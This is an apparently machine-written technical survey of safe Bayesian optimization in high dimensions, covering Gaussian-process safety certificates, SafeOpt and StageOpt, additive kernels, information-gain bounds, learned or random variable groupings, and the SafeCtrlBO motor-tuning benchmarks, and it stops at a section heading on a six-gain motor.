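# Additive kernels and random low-dimensional embeddings in high-dimensional safe Bayesian optimization

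## What does safe Bayesian optimization promise, and why does it stall with many parameters?

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for tuning a machine by trial when a bad trial can do damage. Each trial runs the machine at one setting of its parameters and returns noisy measurements. Every trial, not only the final answer, must satisfy a safety constraint with high probability. The methods work well with a handful of parameters but stall with more, unless the engineer assumes that the unknown functions have a simple structure, such as a sum of terms that each involve one or two parameters, or a dependence on only a few directions in the parameter space.

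For example, a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, has a controller that turns tracking errors into rotor commands. Numbers called gains determine how strongly the controller reacts. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) explains that engineers can compute initial gains from a model of the vehicle but still have to tune them by hand on the real system. Ordinary Bayesian optimization automates this tuning by fitting a probabilistic model to the trials so far and using it to choose the next gains to test. However, the most informative gains usually lie far from the current ones, and testing them often makes the controller unstable and causes a failure early in the search.

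Bayesian optimization is often used to tune parameters on hardware, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that did so. Some machines have far more parameters than a small controller. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) reports tuning up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which accelerates electrons to produce X-ray pulses. Some settings make the machine lose electrons, and those losses have to stay below a fixed limit even while it is being tuned.

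### From measurements to a certificate

A setting x is a list of D parameter values. The search tries to maximize the objective f(x), which measures performance. The safety function g(x) measures how far the machine stays from unsafe behavior, and x is safe when g(x) ≥ 0. For a robot near an obstacle, g could be the smallest distance to the obstacle during a run, minus a margin. Nobody knows f or g in advance, so the search needs a safe seed, a setting that the engineer already knows to be safe. The seed is often a conservative controller that performs badly.

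The usual model for both functions is a Gaussian process (GP), which supplies a predicted value and an uncertainty at every point. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(x, x′), a function that states how strongly the values at two points are assumed to be related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the lengthscale. Two settings one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At three lengthscales the figure is 0.01, and a trial at one setting carries almost no news about the other.

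After t trials with measurements y, the model's prediction μ and variance σ² at a point x are

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x).

Here k_t(x) lists the kernel values between x and each past trial, K_t holds the kernel values among the trials, I is the identity matrix and λ is the assumed noise variance. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value, k(x, x), minus the part that the trials explain. It depends on where the trials took place, not on what they measured, so a wrong kernel can produce a small σ even when the measurements fit the model poorly.

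The standard deviation alone does not provide a guarantee, because the model treats g as a random draw, while the real g is one fixed function. To get a guarantee, the engineer also assumes a limit on the complexity of g. Each kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains weighted sums of the functions k(x, ·) and the limits of such sums. The engineer assumes that the norm of g in this space is at most a number B, the RKHS norm bound. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, g can then change by at most B√(2 − 2k(x, x′)) between x and x′, so a larger B permits steeper drops.

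With that assumption in hand, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the true function stays within β_t standard deviations of the prediction, at all points and all trials at once, where

β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

β is the confidence width. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. γ is the maximum information gain, the most information that a given number of measurements can provide about a function under the chosen kernel. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) introduced it into this kind of analysis. For T measurements, γ equals the largest value of ½ log det(I + K/λ) over all choices of T points. For example, if B = 2, R = 0.1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, then β is about 2.7, and most of it comes from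 B.

Subtracting β standard deviations from the prediction gives a lower confidence bound on g. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) defines the certified safe set as the safe seed plus every point where this bound is at least 0. The algorithm may try only these points.

### One iteration of SafeOpt

Most later work builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015. Safety originally meant that performance itself stayed above a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the algorithm to safety functions separate from the objective. One iteration on a finite grid of candidate settings runs as follows.

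1. Update the models of f and g with the latest measurements and compute the confidence interval of each function at every grid point.
2. Compute the certified safe set. The original version used a Lipschitz constant L, a cap on the slope of g, and admitted a new point x′ only if some certified x had a lower bound on g of at least L‖x − x′‖. In their quadrotor paper Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L, which in practice is one more number to tune, and read the set directly off the lower confidence bound.
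3. Find the possible maximizers: the certified points whose upper bound on f reaches at least the best lower bound on f among certified points. No other certified point can be the best one.
4. Find the expanders: the certified points where a lucky measurement, one equal to the upper bound on g, would certify at least one new point.
5. Among the possible maximizers and expanders, run the trial at the point with the widest confidence interval.

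Early on, this rule places most trials at the edge of the certified set, where uncertainty is greatest. Later, the search alternates between expanding the set and comparing candidates for the maximum. Whenever the engineer stops the search, it returns the certified point with the highest lower bound on f.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which evaluates only expanders until the safe region stops growing and then optimizes f inside that region. This separation suits problems where f and g have different units or come from different measurements. The team used StageOpt to choose spinal stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient, with a 32-channel electrode and 564 trials over ten weeks. It tried no unsafe pattern and surpassed the physician's best choice after about 400 iterations. The result comes from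 only one patient, but few safe optimizers have been tested on a living subject at all.

### The guarantee and its conditions

For both algorithms the safety theorem has the form "if all of this holds, then every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ". The conditions are these:

- The true g belongs to the function space of the kernel in use.
- B is at least as large as the true norm of g.
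- The measurement noise respects the bound R.
- The safe seed really is safe.
- The algorithm uses the β from the formula, and, in the versions with a Lipschitz constant, L is a valid cap on the slope.

The probability covers the whole run, which is a stronger guarantee than one for each trial separately. It refers only to the noise. As Berkenkamp and colleagues note, the theorem would hold even if an adversary chose the function, provided the norm stayed within bounds. This means δ does not account for the chance that the kernel or B is wrong, so setting δ = 0.01 gives a 99 percent chance of safety only if the other conditions hold.

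The performance theorem shows that after enough trials SafeOpt finds a setting within ε of the best value in the safely reachable region. This region consists of the points that a chain of certificates could reach from the seed if g were known to within ε. The theorem does not cover a better safe region that lies across an unsafe gap.

Each of these conditions can fail in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that even a kernel of the right family can fail the first one, because a wrong lengthscale may leave the true function outside the space. They also found that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 on a test function that suited the kernel, 2,862 runs had safety violations. *PACSBO* (2024), a paper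 on estimating the norm from data, explains that too large a value of B makes the search overly cautious, while too small a value can allow unsafe trials. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports no known way to derive a valid bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

### Why many parameters stop the search

Suppose that every condition holds. The search can still go nowhere when D is large.

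One obstacle is that SafeOpt has to classify every point on a grid of candidates at each iteration. With 10 points per axis, two parameters give 100 candidates and ten parameters give 10 billion. Kirschner and colleagues consider the algorithm hard to apply with more than three parameters for this reason. Sui and colleagues ran their synthetic tests on a 25 × 25 grid, which has 625 points. A grid with the same spacing in ten dimensions would have about 95 trillion.

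The grid also enters the theory. For one safety function, the analysis of StageOpt allows the expansion stage to take up to the first t for which

t / (β_t² γ_t) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε²,

where C depends on the noise and N counts the grid points in the largest safely reachable region. This is a worst-case limit and no forecast of a typical run. Still, a promise to finish after a number of trials proportional to billions of grid points is of no use to someone with a few hundred flights to spend.

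The information gain causes a different difficulty. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) describes γ_T as a measure of how hard the optimization task is. For the squared-exponential kernel in D dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues proved that γ_T grows no faster than a constant times (log T)^(D+1). They considered this a weak dependence on dimension, since D appears only as the exponent of a logarithm. That is fair as T goes to infinity, but the bound is little help for a real tuning budget. With D = 10 and constants ignored, (ln T)^11 exceeds T for every T from 4 up to roughly 5 × 10¹⁷. Throughout that range, the tighter bound is the trivial one, which grows in proportion to T because each trial may reveal almost nothing about the others. A larger γ also widens every confidence interval. In the example above, raising γ from 20 to 200 increases β from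 2.7 to 4.0, which shrinks the certified set.

The most stubborn obstacle is the small reach of each certificate. In their quadrotor paper Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that typical kernels can certify only points in the vicinity of past trials. A short calculation shows how small that vicinity is. Take a favorable case, a single measurement without noise that finds g = 1, with a squared-exponential kernel and β = 2. At a point whose kernel value with the trial is k, the prediction is k and the standard deviation is √(1 − k²), so the certificate requires

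k − 2√(1 − k²) ≥ 0, or k ≥ 0.894.

This holds within 0.47 lengthscales of the trial. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and the lengthscale is 0.2, the certified disk covers about 3 percent of the square when there are two parameters. With ten parameters, the ball of the same radius fills about one seven-billionth of the cube. Noise shrinks the certified region further. A faster computer or a better grid would help with the first obstacle but not this one, because the data don't contain the information needed to certify a larger region.

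Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) report in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* that SafeOpt failed to expand the safe region at all from its initial points in a 1,000-dimensional test, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

### Assumptions about f and assumptions about g

To learn about distant settings from one trial, the model needs an assumption about structure. For example, if g depends on only two of the ten parameters, a trial also informs the model about every setting that shares its values for those two. A kernel with this structure built in has a smaller σ at points far from any trial, so the lower bound rises there and the certified set can grow quickly. This gain is valid only if the assumed structure is correct, and the consequences of a wrong assumption depend heavily on which function it concerns.

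If an assumption about f is wrong, the search may look for the maximum in the wrong place, or discard the true maximum in step 3 because its upper bound on f is too low. The engineer then wastes trials and ends up with a mediocre controller. A correct model of g still protects the machine, because every trial comes from the certified safe set, which depends only on g.

If an assumption about g is wrong, the lower bound can be above 0 at a setting where g is negative, which allows the algorithm to run an unsafe trial. The algorithm may even favor such settings, since expanders tend to lie near the edge of the certified set, where a small error in the bound is enough to certify an unsafe setting. The confidence interval may not reveal the mistake before the trial is run.

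This separation requires separate models. In the original SafeOpt and in the 2015 quadrotor work, g was f minus a minimum acceptable performance, so any structure assumed for the objective also applied to the safety function. Joint models can also weaken the separation. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow a kernel that correlates f with g. With such a kernel, performance measurements change the safety bounds, and an error in the modeled correlation can lead the algorithm to certify a setting that it would not certify from the safety measurements alone.

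## How does an additive kernel make the search cheaper?

Under the squared-exponential kernel, two settings are closely related only if all D parameters are close. An additive kernel models a function as a sum of terms that each depend on one or a few parameters, so two settings that share some values remain related however far apart their other values are. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) illustrates the idea with prices. A sun-roof adds roughly the same amount to the price of any car, while the size of a house and its building materials affect its price jointly.

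### The kernel, order by order

The construction starts with a one-dimensional kernel kᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) for each parameter, for example a squared-exponential kernel that compares only the i-th values. The first-order additive kernel is their sum,

k⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = w₁ Σᵢ kᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′),

where the weight w₁ controls how much of the function's variation these terms supply. A function that fits this kernel has the form g(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_D(x_D). Each term can bend in any way that its one-dimensional kernel permits, but the effect of raising one gain is the same whatever the other gains are.

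To let parameters act jointly, Duvenaud and colleagues multiply one-dimensional kernels. The order-q kernel sums these products over all groups of q parameters:

k⁽q⁾(x, x′) = w_q Σ_{i₁ < … < i_q} k_{i₁}(x_{i₁}, x′_{i₁}) · … · k_{i_q}(x_{i_q}, x′_{i_q}).

A product is near its maximum only if the two points being compared have nearly the same values for all q parameters, so its term can take a different value for every combination of those parameters' values. When q = D, there is only one group, and with squared-exponential factors its product is the ordinary D-dimensional squared-exponential kernel. A full additive kernel sums kernels of several orders, each with its own weight.

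Duvenaud and colleagues chose the weights by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the measurements under the model. On data about the strength of concrete, the first-order terms received 71 percent of the weight, and the mean squared error was 0.089, against 0.157 for an ordinary squared-exponential kernel. On data from a simulated robot arm with eight inputs, the eighth-order term received 99.5 percent of the weight, and the two kernels had almost the same error. Not every system has low-order structure, and a robot controller may or may not have it.

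The modeler also decides which groups to include. *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist* (2026) describes two forms in current use. One includes every group up to a maximum order. The other includes only groups that are listed individually. This list is preferably hierarchical, meaning that it includes a pair only if it also includes both of the pair's single-parameter terms.

### Adding thousands of terms without listing them

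With 20 parameters, there are 20 terms of order one, 190 of order two and 1,140 of order three. Across all orders, there are 1,048,575 terms. The Gaussian process needs a kernel value for every pair of trials, and 300 trials make about 45,000 pairs, so summing the terms one by one soon becomes slow.

Duvenaud and colleagues avoid the listing with the Newton–Girard formulas, an old result about symmetric polynomials. For a given pair of settings, let zᵢ be the value of the i-th one-dimensional kernel and let s_k = z₁ᵏ + … + z_Dᵏ be the k-th power sum. Let e_n stand for the sum of all products of n different z's, which is the order-n kernel before weighting. Starting from e₀ = 1,

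e_n = (1/n) Σ_{k=1}^{n} (−1)^{k−1} e_{n−k} s_k.

For three parameters with z = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), the power sums are s₁ = 1.6, s₂ = 1.10 and s₃ = 0.862. Then e₁ = 1.6, and e₂ = ½(1.6 · 1.6 − 1.10) = 0.73, which matches the direct sum 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10. Similarly, e₃ = ⅓(0.73 · 1.6 − 1.6 · 1.10 + 0.862) = 0.09, the product of all three z values. Computing the power sums doesn't require listing the groups, so the work for one pair of settings grows with D² even though the result covers all 2^D − 1 groups. If the modeler stops at order R, the kernel matrix for N trials takes about N²DR operations. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) gives the same recursion with kernel matrices in place of the numbers z.

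The shortcut always includes every group of a given order, so an engineer who wants only the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 7) has to write those terms out. This takes little computation when there are few of them.

### Learning about settings that nobody tried

Suppose g is a sum of one-parameter terms and the engineer has three noiseless measurements: at the seed, at the seed with gain 1 moved to a, and at the seed with gain 2 moved to b. The value with both gains moved follows by arithmetic:

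g(a, b) = g(a, seed) + g(seed, b) − g(seed, seed).

The model's standard deviation at the untried combination is zero. A trial that changes one gain therefore gives information about every setting with the same value of that gain, including combinations the machine has never run.

The reduction in trials grows quickly with the number of parameters. A grid with ten values for each of ten parameters has 10 billion settings, but 91 noiseless trials determine a first-order function on all of them. One trial is at the seed, and nine more for each parameter vary it while the others stay at their seed values. If pairs of parameters may interact, the number rises to 3,736. In a safe search, the algorithm can run a trial only after certifying that it is safe, so the order of the 91 trials depends on which can be certified first, and some may never become available.

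Measurement noise makes the formula's predictions less accurate. With ten parameters, the formula adds ten measurements and subtracts nine times the seed value. If every measurement has an independent error with standard deviation s, the prediction for a setting with all ten gains moved has an error of about 9.5s. Most of this error comes from the seed measurement, and repeating trials at the seed reduces the total toward 3.2s. A Gaussian process weights the measurements better than this formula does, but its long-range predictions still accumulate errors from every term they use.

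Duvenaud and colleagues tested an additive kernel on data from a sum of two sine waves, one along each axis. They trained the model only on points in a small L-shaped area. It recovered both waves and correctly predicted a peak far from any training point, which is not possible with a kernel that depends only on distance.

The additive kernel also lets one trial certify points farther away. The previous section considered one noiseless measurement of g = 1 with β = 2, where a point is certified if its kernel value is at least 0.894. In ten dimensions with lengthscale 0.2, the squared-exponential kernel certified about one seven-billionth of the cube. Suppose a first-order kernel with ten equally weighted terms replaces it, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1. If one parameter changes by any amount and the other nine stay fixed, the kernel value is still at least 0.9, so one trial certifies the full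 range of each parameter when it varies alone. If all ten change together, the trial certifies a ball of radius 1.49 lengthscales instead of 0.47. For a trial at the center of the cube, this ball alone has 100,000 times the volume certified before.

### The function space behind the certificate

This extra reach comes entirely from the assumption that g has a small norm in the function space of the additive kernel. For a kernel k = Σ_I w_I k_I, where I runs over the included groups of parameters, that space contains the functions g = Σ_I g_I with each g_I in the space of its own kernel k_I. In an appendix on the properties of additive kernels, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, give the norm as

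‖g‖² = inf Σ_I ‖g_I‖² / w_I,

where the infimum runs over all ways of splitting g into terms. The split is often not unique. A constant can move from one term to another, and a pair term can absorb a single-parameter term. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* removes the ambiguity by forcing each term to average zero over its inputs. This helps an engineer who wants to read off which gains interact. The certificate doesn't need it, because it depends only on the sum.

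If each term has norm at most B_I, the formula gives ‖g‖² ≤ Σ_I B_I²/w_I, so bounds on the individual terms yield a bound B for the whole function. In the ten-parameter example, every weight is 0.1 and B is 2, which allows ten terms of norm 0.2 each, or one term of norm 0.63 if the others are zero. A term of norm 0.63 can change by at most 0.89 over its whole range, so moving one parameter cannot make g negative, since g started at 1. If g contained a term of norm 2, the certificate for that parameter would be unjustified.

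The norm bound B must be calculated with the same weights as the kernel. For 20 terms of norm 0.5, setting every weight to 1 gives a B of 2.2 and a prior standard deviation of 4.5, while setting every weight to 1/20 gives a B of 10 and a prior standard deviation of 1. Both choices give the same interval at an untried point, with a half-width of 10 before any allowance for noise. Using B from the first choice with the kernel from the second would make the interval far too narrow.

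Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that the norm result is a modeling assumption, and that an arbitrary D-dimensional function may not have a small norm in a low-order space. For instance, the product x₁x₂ lies outside the space of any first-order kernel, so no finite B is valid for it, and a certificate based on such a model can be false.

### Why the information gain grows more slowly

For an additive kernel, the maximum information gain γ_T is at most the sum of the gains of the separate terms. The reason is an inequality between determinants. If K₁ and K₂ are the kernel matrices of two terms at the same trials, then

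log det(I + (K₁ + K₂)/λ) ≤ log det(I + K₁/λ) + log det(I + K₂/λ).

Intuitively, each trial measures only the sum of the terms. Remaining uncertainty about the first term acts as extra noise when estimating the second, so the trials provide less information than they would if each term were measured separately. Applying the inequality repeatedly and choosing the best trials for each term separately gives γ_T ≤ γ_T⁽¹⁾ + … + γ_T⁽ᴹ⁾ for M terms.

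Srinivas and colleagues showed that a squared-exponential term on q parameters has an information gain of order (log T)^(q+1), so M such terms together have at most order M(log T)^(q+1). The dimension D no longer appears in the exponent and enters only through M, which is D for a first-order kernel and D(D − 1)/2 if all pairs are included.

For ten parameters, with constants ignored as before, the squared-exponential bound (ln T)^11 stays above the trivial bound T until roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ trials. The first-order bound 10(ln T)² drops below T at about 340 trials. Including all 45 pairs gives a bound of 45(ln T)³, which drops below T at about 60,000 trials. By this rough estimate, the theory helps with a budget of a few hundred hardware trials only if the model is first-order or includes just a few selected pairs.

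For rougher functions, the bound on γ_T grows faster with T but still linearly with the number of terms. *ALAS* (2026), which builds additive kernels for functions with abrupt changes, bounds γ_T for D single-parameter terms by D times a power of T, up to logarithmic factors. The roughest term sets that power, so roughness in a single parameter makes the whole bound grow faster with T.

The usual measure of an optimizer is its regret, the sum over all trials of the gap between the best possible value of f and the value achieved. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (2026) proves that, for every non-constant continuous kernel on a compact domain, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order √(Tγ_T / log T). This nearly matches the best known upper bounds. A large γ_T therefore means that the problem is hard for any method, and a kernel with a smaller γ_T makes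 the problem itself easier, provided that f belongs to the kernel's function space.

In a safe search, the smaller γ_T also helps by reducing the confidence width β, which raises the lower confidence bound on g at every uncertain point.

### From information gain to regret theorems

*High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models* (Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos, 2015) first applied additive kernels to high-dimensional Bayesian optimization. It divides the parameters into disjoint groups of at most d parameters and proves that γ_T is of order D·dᵈ(log T)^(d+1) for squared-exponential terms, which is linear in D. It also considers the sum over all possible groups of size d, for which γ_T grows as Dᵈ instead.

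Add-GP-UCB also saves computing time. Ordinary Bayesian optimization looks for the setting with the highest upper confidence bound on f, and the computing time this search needs grows exponentially with D. Add-GP-UCB gives each group its own upper bound, the group's mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and maximizes each bound separately. It then combines the values that maximize these bounds into the next setting to try.

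The proof of the regret bound went wrong at this step, which replaces the standard deviation of the sum with the sum of the standard deviations. Kandasamy and colleagues acknowledged an error and credited Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause with finding it. Rolland, Scarlett and colleagues (2018) explain the difficulty in *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Additive Models with Overlapping Groups*. After a noiseless trial, the sum at that setting is known exactly, so the standard deviation of the sum is zero. But the trial doesn't reveal how the sum splits into terms, so the standard deviations of the terms stay positive. The proof needed an upper limit on the ratio of the sum of the standard deviations to the standard deviation of the sum, and there isn't one. The error does not affect the bound on γ_T.

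Rolland and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so gain 3 may interact with gain 1 in one term and with gain 7 in another. They represent the parameters as nodes of a graph and connect two nodes if the parameters share a term. After they add some connections to make the graph suitable, a message-passing algorithm finds the best combination by optimizing one group at a time and passing the result to the neighboring group. Its computation time is exponential only in the size of the largest group in the expanded graph. They extend the information-gain bound to overlapping groups but claim no regret bound for their algorithm.

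*Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features* (Mutný and Krause, 2018) gave the first algorithm for disjoint groups whose average regret provably goes to zero while the number of evaluations in the inner search stays polynomial. The algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the posterior and runs the next trial at that function's maximum. The sampled function is a sum of one term per group, so the algorithm can maximize each term separately without adding up standard deviations.

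Mutný and Krause make sampling fast by approximating the kernel with a fixed set of sines and cosines, whose frequencies come from a numerical integration rule. The approximation error falls exponentially as the set grows, and the time for the central matrix computation drops from order T³ to order T(log T)². The size of the set grows exponentially only with the size of the largest group. They also show that the more common random choice of frequencies can produce unreliable confidence bounds. Unreliable bounds matter more for g than for f, because too narrow an interval around g certifies too many settings as safe.

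Adding up the standard deviations of the terms of the safety constraint g would be safe but overly conservative. The sum is never smaller than the true standard deviation of g, so the lower bound remains valid, but the certified set shrinks. A safe optimizer also cannot tune each group of variables separately, because whether a new value for one group is safe depends on how much margin the other groups leave. The search has to check the combination.

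### Where the groups come from

All these results assume the groups are known, and sometimes an engineer can supply them. For a face detector with 22 thresholds, one per processing stage, Rolland and colleagues linked each threshold only to its two neighbors, reasoning that successive stages behave alike. Their optimizer slightly outperformed a version with disjoint groups, and both found better thresholds than the software's defaults.

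Without such knowledge, the groups have to be learned from data, and there are many candidates. Twenty parameters can be split into ten pairs in 654,729,075 ways. Kandasamy and colleagues draw a modest number of groupings at random and keep the one with the highest marginal likelihood. Rolland and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. They treat each possible connection in the graph as a yes-or-no variable, 190 of them for 20 parameters, and repeatedly resample one at a time given the rest. In their synthetic tests the learned graph converged to the true one, but early in the search there were too few trials to learn from, and a version that started with the true graph performed far better.

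*High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Tree-Structured Additive Models* (2020) narrows the choice to trees, which are graphs of pairwise interactions without cycles. Ziomek and Bou-Ammar (2023), in *Are Random Decompositions all we need in High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation?*, used this method to show how learning the structure from data can fail. They built a function of two variables that looks perfectly additive in one region but has its highest peak in a far corner, where the variables interact. Starting from data in the additive region, the tree learner detected no interaction, and the search never left a lower peak.

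They address this by choosing groups without using the data. Before each trial, their algorithm draws a random tree over the variables, fits the corresponding additive model and optimizes it. The regret bound contains the usual information-gain term plus the total misspecification, which is the sum over trials of the gap between f and the closest function that the tree can represent. If an adversary picks the function, drawing trees uniformly at random gives the smallest expected misspecification of any rule that ignores the data, because the adversary would otherwise put the interaction in the pair that the rule selects least often.

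The random trees beat the learned ones on a 250-dimensional test function, on 74 settings of an integer-programming solver and on 180 weights of a regression model. In lower dimensions the advantage mostly disappeared, and on two benchmarks the learned trees were slightly better. This is good evidence that the search can work well even when the parameters are grouped incorrectly. Kandasamy and colleagues had similarly found that when the true groups contained 11 or more parameters, models with smaller, incorrect groups found better settings within the allowed number of evaluations than the model with the correct groups.

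A random tree decomposition is riskier for the safety function than for the objective, because a single omitted interaction can lead to an unsafe trial even when the average misspecification is low. A tree on 20 parameters contains at most 19 of the 190 pairs, so a random draw omits any particular interaction at least 90 percent of the time. Learning the groups from data is also risky, because a safe search collects data only inside the certified set, usually near the seed, and Ziomek and Bou-Ammar's example shows how misleading local data can be.

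*High-dimensional Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization with Learned Variable Interactions* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect interactions without running extra trials. Its algorithm for problems with several objectives, ViaMOBO, trains a classifier on pairs of past trials to predict which of two settings scores higher. It then takes the best setting so far, changes two parameters separately and together, and uses the predicted rankings to decide whether the two parameters interact. ViaMOBO puts parameters that interact, directly or through a chain of others, into the same group, so the groups are disjoint.

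Rankings suit optimization, where only the order of the candidates matters, but they can miss an interaction that changes the size of an effect and not its direction. For the function x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ with positive inputs, raising either parameter always raises the value, so even a perfect classifier would detect no interaction. In a safety function g, the neglected product term could determine whether g is above or below 0.

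### Low regret is not a certificate

Safety depends on valid confidence intervals for g, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues make explicit for their additive safe optimizer. Regret theorems don't ensure it, because they bound the total shortfall in f over many trials, and a trial that wrecks the machine adds only one finite gap to that total. Several of the algorithms above also begin with trials at random settings, which a safe search cannot allow.

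Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem gives such intervals for an additive kernel, as for any other, if g lies in the additive function space with norm at most B. The analysis by Kandasamy and colleagues gives weaker support for these intervals because it treats the function as a random draw from the Gaussian process. In their experiments, they also used a smaller confidence width than the theoretical one and re-estimated both the kernel settings and the groups every 25 trials. These are reasonable ways to save trials when modeling f, but each change of groups changes the function space for g and the meaning of B, while the confidence theorem assumes one kernel, chosen before the first trial.

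## What have additive safe optimizers done on benchmarks and real machines?

In September 2025, Wang and colleagues published SafeCtrlBO, an additive safe optimizer built for machines with nested controllers. In an electric motor drive, for example, a speed controller compares the actual speed with the desired one and sets a target current. Faster current controllers then set the voltages that produce that current. Each controller has its own gains, and changing one controller changes what the others must do, so it makes sense to tune all the gains together.

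Wang and colleagues justify an additive model by arguing that, because the inner loops settle much faster than the outer one, the cost of a response is roughly a sum of contributions from the inner gains, the outer gains and a few low-order cross terms. This argument applies to the objective f but carries over poorly to the safety functions. One of the motor's safety functions limits the squared control signal. In a nested loop, the inner gains multiply a signal that the outer gains have already multiplied, so the control signal contains products of two gains, and its square contains products of up to four.

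### How SafeCtrlBO picks the next trial

The algorithm fits one additive Gaussian process to f and one to each safety function g. It then follows the two-stage plan of StageOpt, with a cheaper rule for expansion:

1. Compute the certified safe set. A setting belongs to it if the lower bound on every g is at least 0 and the lower bound on f reaches a minimum acceptable performance.
2. Find the boundary of this set, meaning the certified settings where the lower bound on at least one g lies within a small tolerance τ of 0.
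3. For a fixed number of trials, run the boundary setting where the model is most uncertain about f.
4. After that, run the certified setting with the highest upper bound on f.

SafeOpt checks each certified point to see whether a favorable measurement there would certify a new one. SafeCtrlBO skips this check and assumes that good expanders, the points most useful for certifying new ones, lie on the boundary of the certified set. A geometric argument supports this assumption. A straight line from a certified setting x to an uncertified setting x′ leaves the certified set at some point c. Each gain is at least as close to its x′ value at c as it is at x, so the kernel value between c and x′ is at least as high as between x and x′. Judged by the kernel alone, a trial at c is therefore at least as informative about x′ as a trial at x.

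The argument holds only if every setting on the line is available and the kernel decreases as any one parameter moves away. It also doesn't account for past trials. If several of them already lie near c, a trial further inside the set may provide more information about x′. Wang and colleagues present the rule as a heuristic and note that the most uncertain points are often, but not always, at the edge.

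Step 3 uses the uncertainty about f, although expansion depends on g. This makes no difference when f and g share a kernel and a noise level, because the posterior variance then depends only on where the trials took place. With different kernels, the rule can place trials at boundary points where g is already well known.

None of this affects the safety theorem, since every trial still comes from the certified set. But early trials at the edge of that set, as in SafeOpt, are the most likely to be unsafe if β or the kernel is wrong.

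Counting cells gives a worst-case limit on the number of expansion trials. Suppose each of six gains spans five lengthscales, the prior standard deviation is 1, and expansion continues until the standard deviation is at most 0.5 throughout the certified set. With a squared-exponential kernel and no noise, the standard deviation at a distance of r lengthscales from a trial is at most r. Dividing each axis into 25 equal parts gives cells whose diagonal is at most half a lengthscale. The standard deviation is therefore at most 0.5 throughout any cell that contains a trial, so expansion never needs a second trial there and must end within 25⁶ trials, or about 244 million.

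This number of trials is sufficient but not necessary. It treats each trial as if it informed the model only about its own cell, and it covers the whole parameter space when the certified set may be only a small part of it, so real searches can finish far sooner. On the motor, Wang and colleagues stopped expansion after 15 trials because each run of 100 trials took several hours.

### Three test functions

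The synthetic tests used functions of 2, 6 and 10 parameters, with 100 runs on each. Each run started from a random safe seed and had 150 trials in two dimensions or 200 in six and ten. A setting counted as safe if the function's value there was above a threshold, so f and g differed only by a constant. The comparison included three safe line-search methods and swarm versions of SafeOpt and StageOpt, which replace the grid with a swarm of moving candidate points. It also included DuMBO, an additive optimizer without safety constraints.

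No safe method violated a threshold in any run. DuMBO found the best settings on all three functions but violated the threshold in 1,009 trials in two dimensions (7 percent of its trials), 3,820 in six (19 percent) and 12,557 in ten (63 percent). The safe region of a peaked function fills a smaller share of the space as dimensions are added, so an optimizer that ignores the threshold spends more of its trials outside it.

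Zero violations in 100 runs suggests that the true rate on that function is below about 3 percent of runs. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because all the methods used a fixed β of 2. If the lengthscale of 0.2 is in the same units as x, the ten-parameter function, exp(−4‖x‖²), has a norm of about 4.7 under the squared-exponential kernel that the swarm and line-search baselines used. A valid β is at least B, the bound on this norm, so those baselines needed a β of at least 4.7. They stayed safe with 2 because a single smooth peak is far from the worst case. Fiedler and colleagues point out that, in general, heuristics of this kind invalidate all safety guarantees.

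The additive model also had a wide prior, at least as the published formulas define it. In six dimensions the kernel is an unweighted sum of 63 terms, each with variance 1, so its prior standard deviation is 7.9, compared with 1 for an ordinary squared-exponential kernel. Far from the data, the confidence interval extends about 16 in each direction, on a function whose maximum is 3.3. With intervals this wide, the optimizer rarely certifies an unsafe setting as safe.

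### Six gains on a motor

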